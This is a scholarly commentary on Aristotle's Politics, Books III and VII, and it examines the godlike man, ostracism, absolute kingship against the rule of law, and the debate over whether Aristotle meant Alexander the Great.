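Riesbeck describes the ordinary threshold for one-man rule as excellence greater than that of all the others combined. The man with 2,000 units meets it, but only while the city stays small. If another 1,500 ordinary citizens joined, the ordinary citizens together would have 2,500 units, and he would no longer meet it.

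Keyt points out that this comparison leaves out the possibility that the man might govern together with the others. For absolute kingship to be just, he must be better than every group that could rule, including groups he belongs to. If units are simply added, he can never pass this test, because he and one other citizen together always have more than he has alone.

Incommensurability changes the first two results in the table. His worth and theirs no longer have a ratio, so the formula cannot assign the others a third, or even a thousandth. Adding citizens does not help them either, just as no number of dinners equals a good man in worth. Keyt stresses that incommensurable things can still be better or worse than one another. Aristotle holds that knowledge is better than wealth, although they are measured by different standards. Similarly, the godlike man can be superior to the others without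 being superior by any particular amount. On Keyt's reading, the argument needs both the man's superiority, which justifies giving power to him rather than to them, and the incommensurability, which justifies giving him all of it.

Keyt's stricter test remains a problem. If the others' virtue counts for nothing next to the godlike man's, then he and they together are exactly as good as he is alone. To justify his ruling without them, Aristotle would need to show that their participation makes the government worse. It might if they could outvote him, for instance, but an assembly that always took his advice would do no harm. Keyt asks whether an assembly under the godlike man's leadership might be commensurable with him, and answers that Aristotle thinks not, because Aristotle regards it as unnatural for such a man ever to be subject to others. That reason concerns the man's dignity and does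 not establish that the city would be worse governed.

Aristotle also makes the strange claim that one man's virtue can be incommensurable with other people's. In III.12 he applies the Greek word *sumblētos* ("commensurable") to different goods, such as height and virtue, but in III.13 he uses it to compare virtue with virtue. Keyt argues that practical wisdom has no degrees, because it is the ability always to hit the mark, so everyone who has it has it equally. On this view, someone who surpasses good people must have a higher kind of virtue, which Aristotle elsewhere calls heroic. Hatzistavrou thinks instead that one person can be better than another even if both have complete virtue, and that the absolute king surpasses the members of an aristocracy in this way. But if the king is only further along the same scale, it is hard to see why the others should not get a proportionate share.

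### The tallest ears of corn

Aristotle turns to ostracism straight after the lions. He says that democracies aim at equality above everything else, so they temporarily banish anyone who seems too powerful because of wealth, number of friends or some other political influence, a list that does not include virtue.

Aristotle gives several parallels to ostracism. The Argonauts left Heracles behind because he far surpassed the rest of the crew. Thrasybulus, the tyrant of Miletus, sent a messenger to ask Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, for advice. Periander said nothing and cut off the tallest ears in a cornfield until it was level. The messenger did not understand this but reported it, and Thrasybulus realised that he should get rid of the leading men in his city. (Herodotus reverses the two tyrants' roles.) Aristotle thinks that people who condemn this advice are not altogether right, because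 oligarchies and democracies need to do the same thing. Powerful states also do it to weaker ones. Once the Athenians had a firm hold on their empire, they humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos in breach of their treaties.

Aristotle uses these unattractive examples, including the tyrants, to show that the problem is general. It arises even in correct constitutions, where rulers seek the common good. He compares such a ruler to a craftsman. A painter will not give a figure a disproportionately large foot, however beautiful it is. A shipbuilder will not make the stern too large, and a chorus-master will not admit someone who sings louder or better than the rest of the chorus.

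In III.12 the best flute-player gets the best flute, but in III.13 the best singer is kept out of the chorus. The examples are consistent if the flute-player's skill improves the performance while the singer's voice drowns out the others and spoils it. On this reasoning, ostracism is reasonable when a man's superiority, whatever its worth in itself, prevents the citizens from acting together. But the reasoning applies to parts that are out of proportion to a whole, and Aristotle has just said that the godlike man is not a part of the city. If his virtue makes him better at the city's work, he is closer to the flute-player than to the singer.

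In this sense, Aristotle finds "a kind of political justice" in ostracism where the superiority is beyond dispute. The exile need not have done anything wrong. Free people who share a constitution have an interest in keeping it, and one member can grow so powerful that it is no longer really shared. Aristotle says that a king who rules for the common good may also use this sort of compulsion and still be in harmony with his city.

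Aristotle accepts ostracism, or something like it, only as the next best course. It would be better for the lawgiver to arrange the constitution from the start so that it never needs such a remedy. In Book V he suggests using laws to prevent anyone from becoming far more powerful than the rest through friends or money, and sending such men abroad if that fails. He also complains that cities have used ostracism for factional purposes rather than for the good of their constitutions, which fits Plutarch's story about Hyperbolus. In deviant constitutions, where rulers pursue their own interest, ostracism may be expedient and just from the rulers' point of view, but this does not make it just without qualification.

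A lawgiver can limit fortunes and break up political clubs, but he cannot sensibly guard against too much virtue, because according to III.9 the city exists so that its citizens can live well.

### Ruling over Zeus

Aristotle therefore makes an exception. In the best constitution, he says, there would be great doubt about what to do with someone who stood out in virtue, as opposed to strength, wealth or popularity. Nobody would say that the city should expel him. But nobody would say that it should rule over him either, because that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus and dividing up the offices. What remains is for everyone to obey him gladly, as seems natural, so that men like him are kings in their cities for life. (The translation in Sententiae Antiquae's *What To Do With an Exceptional Man?* has "revered" kings at this point, but the Greek adjective, *aidios*, means "everlasting",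 and Jowett and Vander Waerdt both take it to be about how long the men rule.)

The claim that nobody would want to expel such a man is plausible only for the best constitution. The Athenians, for example, expelled Aristides the Just. Vander Waerdt explains why the best constitution is different. Elsewhere a good citizen is someone who serves the constitution he lives under, which in an oligarchy may not take much goodness. In the best constitution the good citizen and the good man are the same, and the city's whole purpose is to educate people in virtue, so it could not banish a man for having too much virtue.

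Vander Waerdt also believes that every other constitution could justly ostracise the godlike man, both to preserve itself and to spare him the injustice of being ruled by his inferiors. This goes a little further than Aristotle, who finds only qualified justice in ostracism and discusses the case of outstanding virtue only for the best constitution. Keyt writes as though absolute kingship were just in any city where a godlike man appeared. Aristotle does not say in III.13 what a decent but ordinary city should do, though such a man would be most likely to meet resistance there.

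His conclusion also depends on the city having only three choices: remove the man, have him take turns ruling and obeying, or obey him. A city might instead ask for his advice and leave the decisions to the assembly, or elect him to the same high office every year and let the voters review his conduct. Aristotle would presumably say that both amount to ruling over Zeus, since the citizens would keep the last word. But that reply relies heavily on the comparison with a god, and the citizens of the best constitution are good people who would be entitled to govern themselves if this man were not among them.

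In III.10 Aristotle objects that rule by the one best man leaves more people without honour than any other arrangement. In III.13 he says that these people will obey gladly, but he does not explain why the loss of honour no longer matters to them.

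## Politics III.14–17: the best man or the best laws

After concluding that the man of surpassing virtue should be king for life, Aristotle asks whether kingship in general is good for every city, only some, or none. According to Riesbeck, the answer matters because Aristotle has already listed kingship among the correct constitutions, and a constitution that never served the common good would not belong among them.

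### Five kinds of king

Kings differed greatly in how much they controlled, so Aristotle first sorts them into five kinds. In *Catching the Wren*, a study of Aristotle on one-man rule, Buekenhout (2019) notes that the list starts with Sparta, then moves to foreign peoples and then to earlier times.

| King | Where Aristotle places him | His powers | How he gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General for life | Sparta | Command in war and some religious duties, under law | Birth or election |
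| Non-Greek king | Some foreign peoples | Close to a tyrant's, but under law | Birth |
| Elected dictator (*aisymnētēs*) | Greek cities of the past | Close to a tyrant's, but under law | Election, for life, for some years or for a task |
| Heroic king | The age of legend | War, lawsuits and most sacrifices, under law | Birth, from an ancestor who had helped the people |
| Absolute king | No example | Everything, according to his own will | Surpassing virtue |

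Aristotle illustrates the Spartan kind of kingship with Homer's Agamemnon, who put up with insults in the assembly but could execute a shirker on campaign. The *aisymnētēs* was in effect an elected tyrant. The people of Mytilene chose Pittacus to lead them against a party of exiles, and one of the exiles, the poet Alcaeus, complained in a drinking song that the whole city had made this low-born man its tyrant and was shouting his praises. The first heroic kings had earned their position by leading the people in war, teaching them skills, bringing them together or winning them land. Their descendants gave up some of their powers and lost others to the people, until in some cities the king only performed sacrifices.

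An absolute king controls everything that a city or a people would otherwise control in common. Aristotle calls this *pambasileia*, "all-kingship", and compares it to running a household. H. Rackham's translation has "domestic mastership", which suggests a master ruling slaves. Jowett's "household management" is better, since Aristotle means the head of a family ruling free people.

Every king on the list except the absolute one rules under law. Riesbeck takes this to mean that rules and procedures, whether customary or written, limit what the king may do. But all five kinds of king have willing subjects, and Buekenhout takes this consent to be what distinguishes kings from tyrants. An absolute king and a tyrant both stand above the law, so they can't be told apart by their legal powers.

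Aristotle then reduces the five kinds to two, the Spartan general and the absolute king, because the others mostly fall between them in power. He soon sets the general aside too, because a general for life is an official whom any constitution could include, even a democracy. At Epidamnus, for example, one man was in charge of the administration, and Opus had a similar official with less power. Whether to create such a post is a question about particular laws, whereas absolute kingship is a constitution in its own right. Riesbeck adds that the more limited a king's authority is, the more he resembles one official among others, so the absolute king is the clearest case for deciding whether kingship is a good form of government.

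### Doctors and written rules

In III.15 Aristotle asks whether it is better to be ruled by the best man or by the best laws. Supporters of kingship argue that laws state only general principles and give no instructions for particular situations. They say it is foolish to practise any skill entirely by written rules. Even Egyptian doctors, who had to follow a set treatment, could change it after the fourth day, or earlier at their own risk. Plato's visitor from Elea had made much the same argument, using the example of a doctor who comes home early from abroad.

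The Egyptian example supports the rule of law at least as much as it supports kingship. Doctors had to follow the standard treatment for the first few days and could then use their judgement, so a written rule settled when they could depart from the written rules. Aristotle does not say this, but he similarly replies that a ruler also needs the general principle. He adds that something free of passion is better than something in which passion is innate, and that law has no passion, while every human soul does. The supporters of kingship answer that an individual makes up for this by deliberating better about particular cases.

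Aristotle accepts part of each side's case, concluding that the best man must be a lawgiver and that there must be laws, which have authority except where they go wrong. He then asks whether the one best man or all the citizens should settle the cases that law cannot decide, or cannot decide well. The comparison is now between one man and many rather than between a man and the laws, and Aristotle has already given an argument for the many in III.11.

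### Why a crowd is harder to corrupt

Aristotle repeats the comparison with the shared feast and points out that assemblies already judge particular cases. He then argues that the many are harder to corrupt than the few, just as a large amount of water is harder to spoil than a small amount. A single angry judge will judge badly, but it is hard for everyone to get angry and go wrong at the same time.

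Suppose, for illustration, that a judge loses his temper in one case out of ten. If five such judges vote, and their tempers are independent, at least three will be angry together in fewer than one case in a hundred. But people in a crowd affect one another, and a speaker who knows how to enrage an audience may anger all five judges at once, in which case they are no safer than a single judge. Aristotle's argument therefore depends on people keeping their tempers independently of one another, which is difficult in an assembly.

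Aristotle requires the many to be free men who never act against the law and only fill the gaps it has to leave. If that is too much to expect of a large number, he supposes only that most of them are good men and good citizens, and he thinks they would obviously be harder to corrupt than the one good ruler. An opponent might object that the many will split into factions, while one man cannot. Aristotle replies that these men are as good in soul as the one ruler. He calls the rule of several good men aristocracy and concludes that cities should prefer it to kingship if they can find enough men of similar quality.

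Aristotle uses the same condition to explain why kings disappeared. Early cities were small and had few outstanding men, so they made kings of those who had done them service. When many men of equal merit appeared, they would no longer accept one man above them, and they set up a shared constitution. Their successors began to make money out of public office, which led to oligarchy, then tyranny, then democracy. Now that cities have grown, Aristotle thinks, it may be hard for anything except democracy to arise. This tidy history does not match the more varied account of tyranny in Book V, where some tyrants had been popular leaders and others kings or high officials. But it shows that he regards kingship as a response to a shortage of good men.

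### The king's children and his guards

Aristotle asks whether the king's children should inherit the throne, even if kingship is best. If they do, and they turn out as badly as some kings' sons have, the result will be disastrous. A supporter of kingship may say that the king will not leave power to such children, although he could. Aristotle finds this hard to believe, because withholding power from them would take more virtue than human nature allows.

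He also asks whether the king should have an armed force. Without one, the king could not deal with people who refused to obey, and even a king who never broke the law would need some force to protect the laws. Aristotle thinks it is fairly easy to decide how strong a lawful king's guard should be. It should be stronger than any individual or group of individuals but weaker than the people as a whole. Earlier Greeks followed this principle in giving guards to an *aisymnētēs*, and when Dionysius asked the Syracusans for a bodyguard, somebody advised them to give him one of that size. The advice was sensible, but it did not save Syracuse. In Book V, Aristotle lists Dionysius among the popular leaders who made themselves tyrants.

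Aristotle gives no answer for a king who rules by his own will. He turns to that king in III.16.

### Who is speaking in III.16

The sentence "The law is reason unaffected by desire" belongs to a case that other people make against absolute kingship, though it is easy to quote as Aristotle's own opinion. In Michael Pakaluk's translation of part of the chapter, Aristotle's *Politics (Excerpts)* (2012), the argument begins with what "some people consider" and continues with "they say" and "they agree". At the end of the chapter, in Rackham's version, Aristotle describes it as more or less the case of "those who argue against kingship". *The “God-Like Man” Versus the “Best Laws”* (2009) accordingly treats these chapters as a staged debate with Aristotle as the umpire.

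Aristotle may agree with some of the arguments he hears as umpire. In III.15 he had already used the idea that law is free of passion to answer the supporters of kingship, and in III.17 he accepts that the case against kingship is true for some cities. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the sentence as a view he rejects, though his own position is narrower because he allows an exception.

The opponents argue that people who are alike by nature have the same worth and the same claim in justice. Giving equals unequal honours is wrong, just as giving people with different bodies the same food and clothing is harmful. Equals should therefore take turns in ruling and obeying. Taking turns requires an order, and an order is already a law, so the opponents conclude that it is better for law to rule than for any one citizen to do so. If some people do govern better than others, the city should appoint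 them as guardians and servants of the laws, which is close to what Plato recommended in the *Laws*.

The defenders of law answer the complaint about particular cases by saying that law can provide for its own gaps. Officials learn from the laws how to judge and then decide what the laws leave open "according to the best of their judgement", a phrase Rackham traces to the oath of Athenian jurors. The laws also allow people to amend them when experience suggests something better. Plato's comparison of law to a stubborn, ignorant man does not fit a city where courts use discretion and citizens can revise the rules, though it does fit a code that nobody may change.

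### Reason without desire

The opponents say that whoever wants law to rule wants God and reason alone to rule, but whoever wants a man to rule adds a wild animal as well. Desire is like a wild animal, they argue, and passion distorts the judgement of rulers, even the best of men. They conclude that law is *nous* (intellect) without *orexis* (desire or appetite), which Rackham translates as "wisdom without desire" and Pakaluk as "intelligence but without desire".

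A law about theft, for example, applies to whoever steals. The people who wrote it did not know which of their friends or enemies would stand trial, so they could not easily write it to help or harm them. A ruler who decides each case as it arises knows who will gain and who will lose. Law is impartial mainly because lawgivers lack this knowledge, so it can be impartial even though they had passions of their own.

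The law's freedom from desire does not guarantee that it is good. Aristotle objects in III.10 that a law may be oligarchic or democratic, and then the rule of law is no better than the rule of the class that made it. A law that bars the poor from office, for example, applies to every poor man alike but is still unfair to all of them. Freedom from desire therefore protects people against a judge's spite or favouritism, but much less against a ruling class that legislates for itself.

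The opponents next attack the comparison with medicine. A doctor has no reason to treat a patient wrongly out of friendship, since he earns his fee by curing people, whereas officials do many things out of spite or to win favour. If a patient suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor to kill him, he would rather look up the treatment in a book. Plato's doctor was always honest and skilled, but the opponents ask what to do when people cannot be sure of that.

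Even an honest doctor calls in other doctors when he is ill, and athletic trainers go to other trainers, because they do not trust themselves to judge their own case under the influence of feeling. People who want justice therefore look for something neutral, which is the law. The opponents add that custom is more authoritative than written law and concerns more important things. They say a man might be a safer ruler than written law, but not safer than customary law.

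### Many eyes and hands

The remaining arguments concern what one person can get done. A king cannot easily watch over many things, so he will have to appoint officials under him. The opponents ask what difference it makes whether the city has these officials from the start or the king appoints them later. It does make a difference, because the king's appointees depend on him and he can dismiss them. But the argument does show that a king never does all the ruling himself.

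They also argue that if a good man deserves to rule because he is better, then two good men are better than one. They quote Homer's line about two men going together and Agamemnon's wish for ten advisers like Nestor. They think it would be strange if one person saw better with two eyes, or acted better with two hands, than many people with many. Kings themselves already share power with their friends, who serve as extra eyes, ears, hands and feet.

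The opponents argue that a king who follows this practice needs helpers who are his friends, since others will not do what he wants. But a friend is someone equal and alike, so a king who thinks his friends should share in ruling must also think that his equals should rule as he does.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people can carry out a king's orders out of respect, or for pay, without being his friends in this sense. Aristotle also recognises friendships between unequals, such as father and son, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. But he says there (VIII.7) that friendship becomes impossible when the gap is very large, as it is with the gods, and that people far below a king do not expect to be his friends. A godlike man could therefore escape the dilemma by having no friends among his subjects, but he would then have to rule through people who were not close to him.

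### The verdict of III.17

Aristotle's answer is that all this may be true of some people and not of others. Some are naturally suited to the rule of a master, some to a king and some to political rule, and each is just and beneficial for the people it suits. Nobody is naturally suited to tyranny or to any other deviant constitution. He then distinguishes the peoples who suit each of the three correct constitutions:

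- A people suited to kingship naturally "bears" a family outstanding in the virtue needed for political leadership.
- A people suited to aristocracy can live as free men under leaders whose virtue fits them for political office.
- A people suited to a polity is a military population who can both rule and obey, under a law that distributes offices among the well-to-do by merit.

The translators disagree about the first of these. In Rackham's and Jowett's versions the people can produce such a family, but in W. Ellis's version they are used to submitting to one. The Greek verb, *pherein*, can mean either "produce" or "endure", as "bear" can in English. On Ellis's reading, a city is ready for a king only if its people will accept him, however good he is. On the other reading, producing the family is enough, and the people's willingness to accept a king has to come from something else.

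Aristotle says that where people are alike and equal, it is neither beneficial nor just for one man to have authority over all of them. This holds whether there are laws or the man himself takes their place, and whether ruler and subjects are all good or all bad. Even a man who is better than the rest has no such right unless he is so much better that his virtue exceeds that of all the others. Then it is just for him to be king with authority over everything. The same holds for a whole family of this kind.

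This wording is weaker than the "no comparison" of III.13, because a man could exceed all the others combined and still be comparable with them. Buekenhout thinks Aristotle has the same man in mind in both chapters, and the cross-references in III.17 support this reading. If so, the stricter condition of III.13 still applies, and III.17 only states it more briefly.

Aristotle gives two reasons for obeying the man. The first is that superiority gives a claim to rule, an argument that the founders of aristocracies, oligarchies and democracies all use, though each has a different kind of superiority in mind. The second, repeated from III.13, is that it would not be right to kill, exile or ostracise such a man, or to make him take his turn in obeying, so the city should obey him permanently.

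He supports this with a sentence about wholes and parts, which English translators render very differently. In Rackham's translation, it is not natural "for the part to overtop the whole", but this man has come to overtop the whole community. Carnes Lord, whose translation Buekenhout uses, reads it the same way. Jowett writes that the whole is naturally superior to the part and that the outstanding man stands to the others "in the relation of a whole to a part". Ellis leaves out the whole and the part and writes that it is unnatural "that what is highest should ever be lowest".

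Rackham's and Lord's translations are closer to the Greek, but they make the argument harder to follow. If parts do not naturally surpass the whole, a man who surpasses it is an anomaly, like the oversized foot that the painter leaves out of his picture, and one might expect the city to remove him. Jowett avoids this problem by making the man the whole. The conclusion then follows easily, but it is odd to call one inhabitant of a city the whole and the others its parts, and this is not quite what is in the Greek. Scholars have proposed several solutions, and the choice among them affects whether the other citizens keep any share in the city.

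### Which objections survive

No objection that depends on equality holds against a man of surpassing virtue. The rule that equals should take turns does not apply to him, because he has no equals. Aristotle's preference for aristocracy does not apply either, because he prefers it only if several men of the same quality can be found. The reply about factions also fails, because it assumes that the many are as good as the one.

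It answers the objection about passion less completely. For Aristotle, a man of full virtue wants the right things, so his desires do not conflict with his reason. But the opponents had said that passion distorts even the best rulers, and Aristotle does not argue in III.17 that this man will remain as he is after decades of unchecked power. If he did begin to change, he would be judging his own case, like a sick doctor treating himself, and nobody would have the authority to tell him so.

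The godlike man's virtue solves the problem of succession only while he is alive. Aristotle says that refusing the throne to a bad son would take more than human virtue. This man has such virtue, so he can be trusted to disinherit a bad son, but he still needs a successor, and by definition no one in the city compares with him. Aristotle's remark about a whole family might help. Buekenhout considers whether it refers to brothers who rule together or to rule that passes from father to son, and prefers the second. Hereditary rule works as long as each son is as good as his father. When one is not, the city has to return to political rule, with citizens who may never have held office.

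Guards raise a different problem. If everyone obeys the king gladly, he needs none. If some refuse, a guard weaker than the people as a whole leaves the citizens able to overthrow him, so his power depends in practice on their agreement. A guard stronger than the people would make him safe, but it would also protect a king who had gone bad, or a worthless heir. Aristotle's rule for the lawful king seems wiser here too, and he could have extended it to the absolute king without contradiction, since he thinks kings rule willing subjects anyway.

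Virtue does least to answer the objection that one man's attention is limited. However good and wise he is, he will need judges, generals and tax collectors, none of them as good as he is, and he will have to give them general rules in advance for cases he will never see. So even under a man who is himself a law, most people would deal with officials applying rules much like ordinary laws, with all the faults that supporters of kingship complained about. In a passage of *Movement of Animals* that Buekenhout quotes, Aristotle says that once a city has good order, it no longer needs a separate monarch to preside over each task. It runs by habit, as the parts of an animal do their work without a soul in each of them.

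Homer's line about two men going together raises a similar difficulty, because a second person may notice something that even the best man has missed. But an adviser could do this without sharing in the decision, so the argument shows that the king should listen to others and leaves open whether they should have a vote.

### A superiority that everyone can see

Aristotle returns to the outstanding man in Book VII, where he describes the best constitution. In VII.3 (1325b10–14) he says that if someone is superior in virtue and in the capacity to do the best things, it is noble to follow him and just to obey him. He requires the capacity as well as the virtue because a ruler has to act. Buekenhout reports that Eckart Schütrumpf thinks the passage concerns a man who is merely better than others, because Aristotle does not call him incomparable. Buekenhout replies that the man has the same two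 qualities as in III.13 and that Aristotle demands obedience to him in the same words. Buekenhout seems right, because a duty to obey anyone who was slightly better would conflict with what Aristotle says about equals taking turns at ruling.

VII.14 (1332b16–27) adds a condition that Book III lacks. If some people differed from the rest as much as gods and heroes supposedly differ from human beings, first in body and then in soul, it would clearly be better for the same people always to rule. But their superiority would have to be indisputable and evident to their subjects. Aristotle says such superiority is not easy to find. The explorer Scylax had reported that kings in India were far superior to their subjects, but Aristotle knows of nothing like it among the people he is writing for. He concludes that, for many reasons, all the citizens must take turns ruling and obeying.

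According to Buekenhout, Richard Kraut thinks the rulers of VII.14 would have to be even better than the king of Book III, because their subjects are the well-educated and virtuous citizens of the best city. Buekenhout disagrees, since Aristotle describes both in nearly the same terms. On either view, the requirement that everyone can see the superiority is demanding. Aristotle says in Book I that beauty of soul is harder to see than beauty of body, and superiority of soul would entitle this man to rule. A city could fail to recognise a godlike man, or take an impressive impostor for one. Xenophon's Cyrus, who wore Median robes, understood how much people judge by appearances.

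Writing about actual cities in Book V (1313a3–10), Aristotle says that kingships no longer arise, and that the monarchies that do arise are more like tyrannies. He explains that kingship is rule over willing subjects with authority over important matters, but now many men are alike, and nobody stands out enough to match the greatness and dignity of the office. People therefore will not willingly put up with a king, and if someone gains power by force or deceit, they regard him as a tyrant. He adds that kingship ends easily, because a king is no longer a king once his subjects don't want him, while a tyrant can go on ruling unwilling subjects.

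## Whether Aristotle had Alexander the Great in mind

Aristotle says in Book V that nobody now stands out enough to be a true king. Yet he had taught Alexander the Great, who conquered the Persian Empire and, near the end of his life, seems to have wanted recognition as a god. Many readers have therefore taken the godlike man of III.13 to be Alexander. If they are right, the chapter may be a compliment to a patron, or even propaganda, and Aristotle may not have meant its argument about fair shares very seriously.

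### A tutor with friends at court

Aristotle's father had been physician to Amyntas III, Alexander's grandfather, and Aristotle's nephew Callisthenes later went with Alexander to Asia. Aristotle began teaching Alexander in about 343 BC and taught him for several years. Buekenhout finds that nobody entirely denies that Aristotle taught Alexander, but that scholars disagree about how much of Alexander's education he provided. Onesicritus and Marsyas of Pella, two early writers on the subject, do not mention him as a tutor. Plutarch, writing more than four centuries later, says that Philip sent for Aristotle as the most famous philosopher of the day, although Aristotle was not yet the most famous.

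In the *Vita Marciana*, an anonymous biography from late antiquity, Philip and his wife Olympias set up a statue of Aristotle beside their own. The biographer credits Aristotle with persuading Philip to spare Eresus, and Alexander to rebuild Stagira, which Philip had destroyed. He also claims that Aristotle accompanied Alexander on campaign and warned him of bad omens before the Persian war, although Aristotle was teaching in Athens during those years. The text survives in one damaged manuscript, and Mesquita and Mota (2026), in *Ancient Lives of Aristotle II*, call it severely incomplete. Aristotle's friendship with Antipater is easier to believe. The biographer quotes a letter in which Aristotle tells Antipater that life in Athens is troublesome and jokes about the city's supply of informers with a line of Homer about fruit ripening without end.

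These connections gave Aristotle a reason to speak well of Macedonian kings, but they do not show that he did so in the *Politics*. None of his surviving works mentions Alexander.

### The lost book On Kingship

Aristotle wrote a work for Alexander called *On Kingship*, which ancient catalogues list as a single book. Many scholars date it to shortly before or after Alexander came to the throne in 336 BC. It is lost, and the reports about it are short and hard to reconcile.

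According to the *Vita Marciana*, Aristotle wrote a book on kingship for Alexander, to benefit all mankind by teaching him how to be a king. It impressed Alexander so much that when he had helped nobody he would say, "Today I have not been king." The anecdote is suspicious, because Suetonius tells a similar story about the Roman emperor Titus, and Themistius, an orator of the fourth century AD, gives Titus almost the same words. But Aristotle may well have told Alexander to be a benefactor. Isocrates had given Philip that advice, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VIII.11) Aristotle bases a king's friendship with his subjects on the benefits he gives them.

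While trying to compose a letter of advice himself, Cicero told his friend Atticus that he had with him what Aristotle and the historian Theopompus had written to Alexander. He remarked that they had written things that did them honour and also pleased the king. Cicero gives no title, so Aristotle's work may not be *On Kingship*. If it is, Aristotle could be tactful when he addressed Alexander directly, but he had less need for tact in the *Politics*, which discusses the case against kingship at length.

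According to Plutarch, Aristotle told Alexander to be a leader to the Greeks and a master to foreigners, caring for the Greeks as friends and kinsmen and treating the others like animals or plants. Alexander ignored him, and Plutarch thinks he was right to. The geographer Strabo knew a milder version, in which unnamed advisers recommend treating Greeks as friends and foreigners as enemies. Scholars often assign the advice to a letter or to a lost work on colonies. It fits Aristotle's claim in the *Politics* that non-Greeks are more slavish by nature, but it fits poorly with the idea that he had Alexander in mind as the absolute king, because a leader of the Greeks in this sense commands their armies and leaves their cities to govern themselves.

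Benefiting all mankind obviously conflicts with treating most of it like animals. Buekenhout tries to resolve this with a passage from Isocrates, who told Philip to do good to the Greeks, be king to the Macedonians and rule as many foreigners as possible, and promised that all of them would be grateful. Aristotle could have reasoned similarly, but Buekenhout admits that his reconstruction is conjecture.

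Themistius also reports that Aristotle corrected Plato's demand for philosopher-kings, saying that a king need not be a philosopher, and that philosophy may even get in his way, but that he should listen to true philosophers. Valentin Rose, who collected the fragments of Aristotle's lost works, assigned this one to *On Kingship*. Olof Gigon, a later editor, put it among the fragments that belong to no known book. The advice suits an ordinary king better than the godlike man, whose practical wisdom exceeds that of anyone who might advise him.

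*On Kingship* would matter more if Aristotle had reused it in the *Politics*, as the French scholar Raymond Weil thought he had. In III.15 Aristotle proposes to "run through" the difficulties about absolute kingship, and Weil took the verb to imply that he had already treated them at length elsewhere. The chapters on kingship also begin and end with the words "on kingship", like a separate piece. Buekenhout allows that they may draw on an earlier dialogue, but not one written for Alexander, since a book of advice to a reigning king would hardly have included so many arguments against kings. The ancient commentator Philoponus supports this view, since he classes what Aristotle wrote on kingship at Alexander's request with the letters, as writings for particular people, rather than with general works such as the *Physics*.

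### From Hegel to Kelsen

In his early nineteenth-century *Lectures on the History of Philosophy*, Hegel assumed that Aristotle was thinking of Alexander, whom nobody, not even the law, could rule. Hegel believed Greek democracy had decayed so far by then that Aristotle could no longer see any merit in it. He relied on how well the description fits Alexander, and he overlooked the merit Aristotle finds in the judgement of the many in III.11.

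In 1948 W. W. Tarn, a biographer of Alexander, argued from the grammar of the passage that Aristotle must have had one man in mind, who could only be Alexander. Aristotle speaks of godlike men in the plural, changes to the singular for "a God among men", and then goes back to the plural. But Aristotle opens the passage with "one person", adds "or a number of persons", and moves between singular and plural throughout. "A God among men" was also an old phrase. Buekenhout traces it through Isocrates and Plato to Homer, whose Priam uses it of his dead son Hector.

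Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who defended democracy on the ground that nobody possesses the truth about values, treated Aristotle as an agent of Macedonian propaganda in a 1937 article, which Gontier (2022) summarises in *Aristote démocrate ?*. Kelsen thought Aristotle wanted to make the Athenians, who were attached to democracy, accept the monarchy of Philip and Alexander.

Kelsen starts from Aristotle's comparison of a universe under one God to a city under one ruler. He takes the godlike king to be the political counterpart of this God, the unmoved mover. Aristotle writes "if there is" such a man or family, but Kelsen regards the "if" as a rhetorical device, since Philip and Alexander existed and received divine honours in their lifetimes. On Kelsen's reading, Aristotle's unstated conclusion is that hereditary monarchy is best.

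Aristotle's God does nothing except contemplate. Kelsen connects this with Aristotle's high regard for the contemplative life, which Kelsen thinks teaches citizens to find happiness in study and leave government to the king. He finds the same purpose in Aristotle's willingness to count as citizens people who merely obey the laws.

Kelsen knew that Aristotle also says good things about democracy. He argued that Aristotle did not want to offend the Athenians and had no need to, because the Macedonian kings let each city manage its own affairs. They protected the cities from attack and upheld slavery and private property, both of which Aristotle defends. A moderate democracy could therefore exist comfortably inside their empire.

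This last point is the best part of Kelsen's case, because it explains how someone could write about self-governing cities under Macedonian rule without seeming out of date. But the theory is hard to test, because Kelsen treats Aristotle's praise of monarchy as his real opinion and his praise of democracy as tact, and a reader with the opposite prejudice could reverse the two.

Eric Voegelin, Kelsen's former pupil and later opponent, read the same passages differently in 1957. Gontier reports that Voegelin found no political counterpart to the unmoved mover in Aristotle, for whom the polis remained the perfect form of political life. In Books VII and VIII, which Kelsen did not use, the city exists partly to make contemplation possible, so philosophers have good reason to care how it is governed. Voegelin read "if there is such a man" as "if there were", and thought that Aristotle dismissed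 the idea as an anachronism. The Greek supports neither Kelsen nor Voegelin, because Aristotle uses an ordinary open condition, which does not imply that such a man exists or that he doesn't.

Aristotle's remarks about actual Macedonian kings are harder to reconcile with Kelsen's theory. In V.10 he credits the early ones with earning their position by winning land for their people. But later in the chapter he names three more recent kings, Archelaus, Amyntas and Philip, among the monarchs whose subjects attacked them, mostly in revenge for insults or sexual abuse. He says Pausanias killed Philip because the king had let Attalus's friends abuse him. An agent of Macedon would have had little reason to bring up this story about Alexander's father.

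### A king over cities and nations

More recently, Nagle (2000), in *Alexander and Aristotle's Pambasileus*, defends the historical reading without relying on propaganda. He argues that the absolute king is "a real, existential king" who rules justly over cities and nations, not a hypothetical element in Aristotle's theory of fair shares. His evidence includes the definition in III.14, where Aristotle compares absolute kingship to household management for a city and for one or more nations. Nagle thinks this differs from the other passages on the subject, which concern a single city. Alexander's empire, unlike any Greek polis, contained several nations.

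Buekenhout replies that the other passages are not all about cities, since Aristotle mentions the kings of India in VII.14. This weakens the contrast, though Aristotle does not call them absolute kings. A simpler answer is that a definition has to cover every possible case. Persian kings had ruled many nations for two centuries, so Aristotle did not need Alexander's example to know that one man could rule several.

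Victor Ehrenberg rejected the identification of the godlike man with Alexander in 1938, and so does Buekenhout, who points out that Aristotle introduces absolute kingship in the *Politics* through an argument about who deserves to rule. It is also the only one of the five kinds of kingship in III.14 without a historical example.

Buekenhout also doubts that Aristotle would have thought Alexander qualified. In Book I Aristotle compares a king to a father, who is older than those he rules, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that young men lack the experience to profit from lectures on politics. Alexander became king at twenty and died in his early thirties. He also had a violent temper, a fault Aristotle's godlike man is supposed to be free of, and killed his friend Clitus in a drunken quarrel. The Roman writer Aelian quotes a letter in which Aristotle tries to calm Alexander by telling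 him that people get angry with their superiors, not their inferiors, and "you have no equal". This resembles III.13, where the outstanding man also has no equals. But the letter may not be genuine, and in the *Rhetoric* Aristotle says nearly the opposite, that contempt from inferiors makes people angry.

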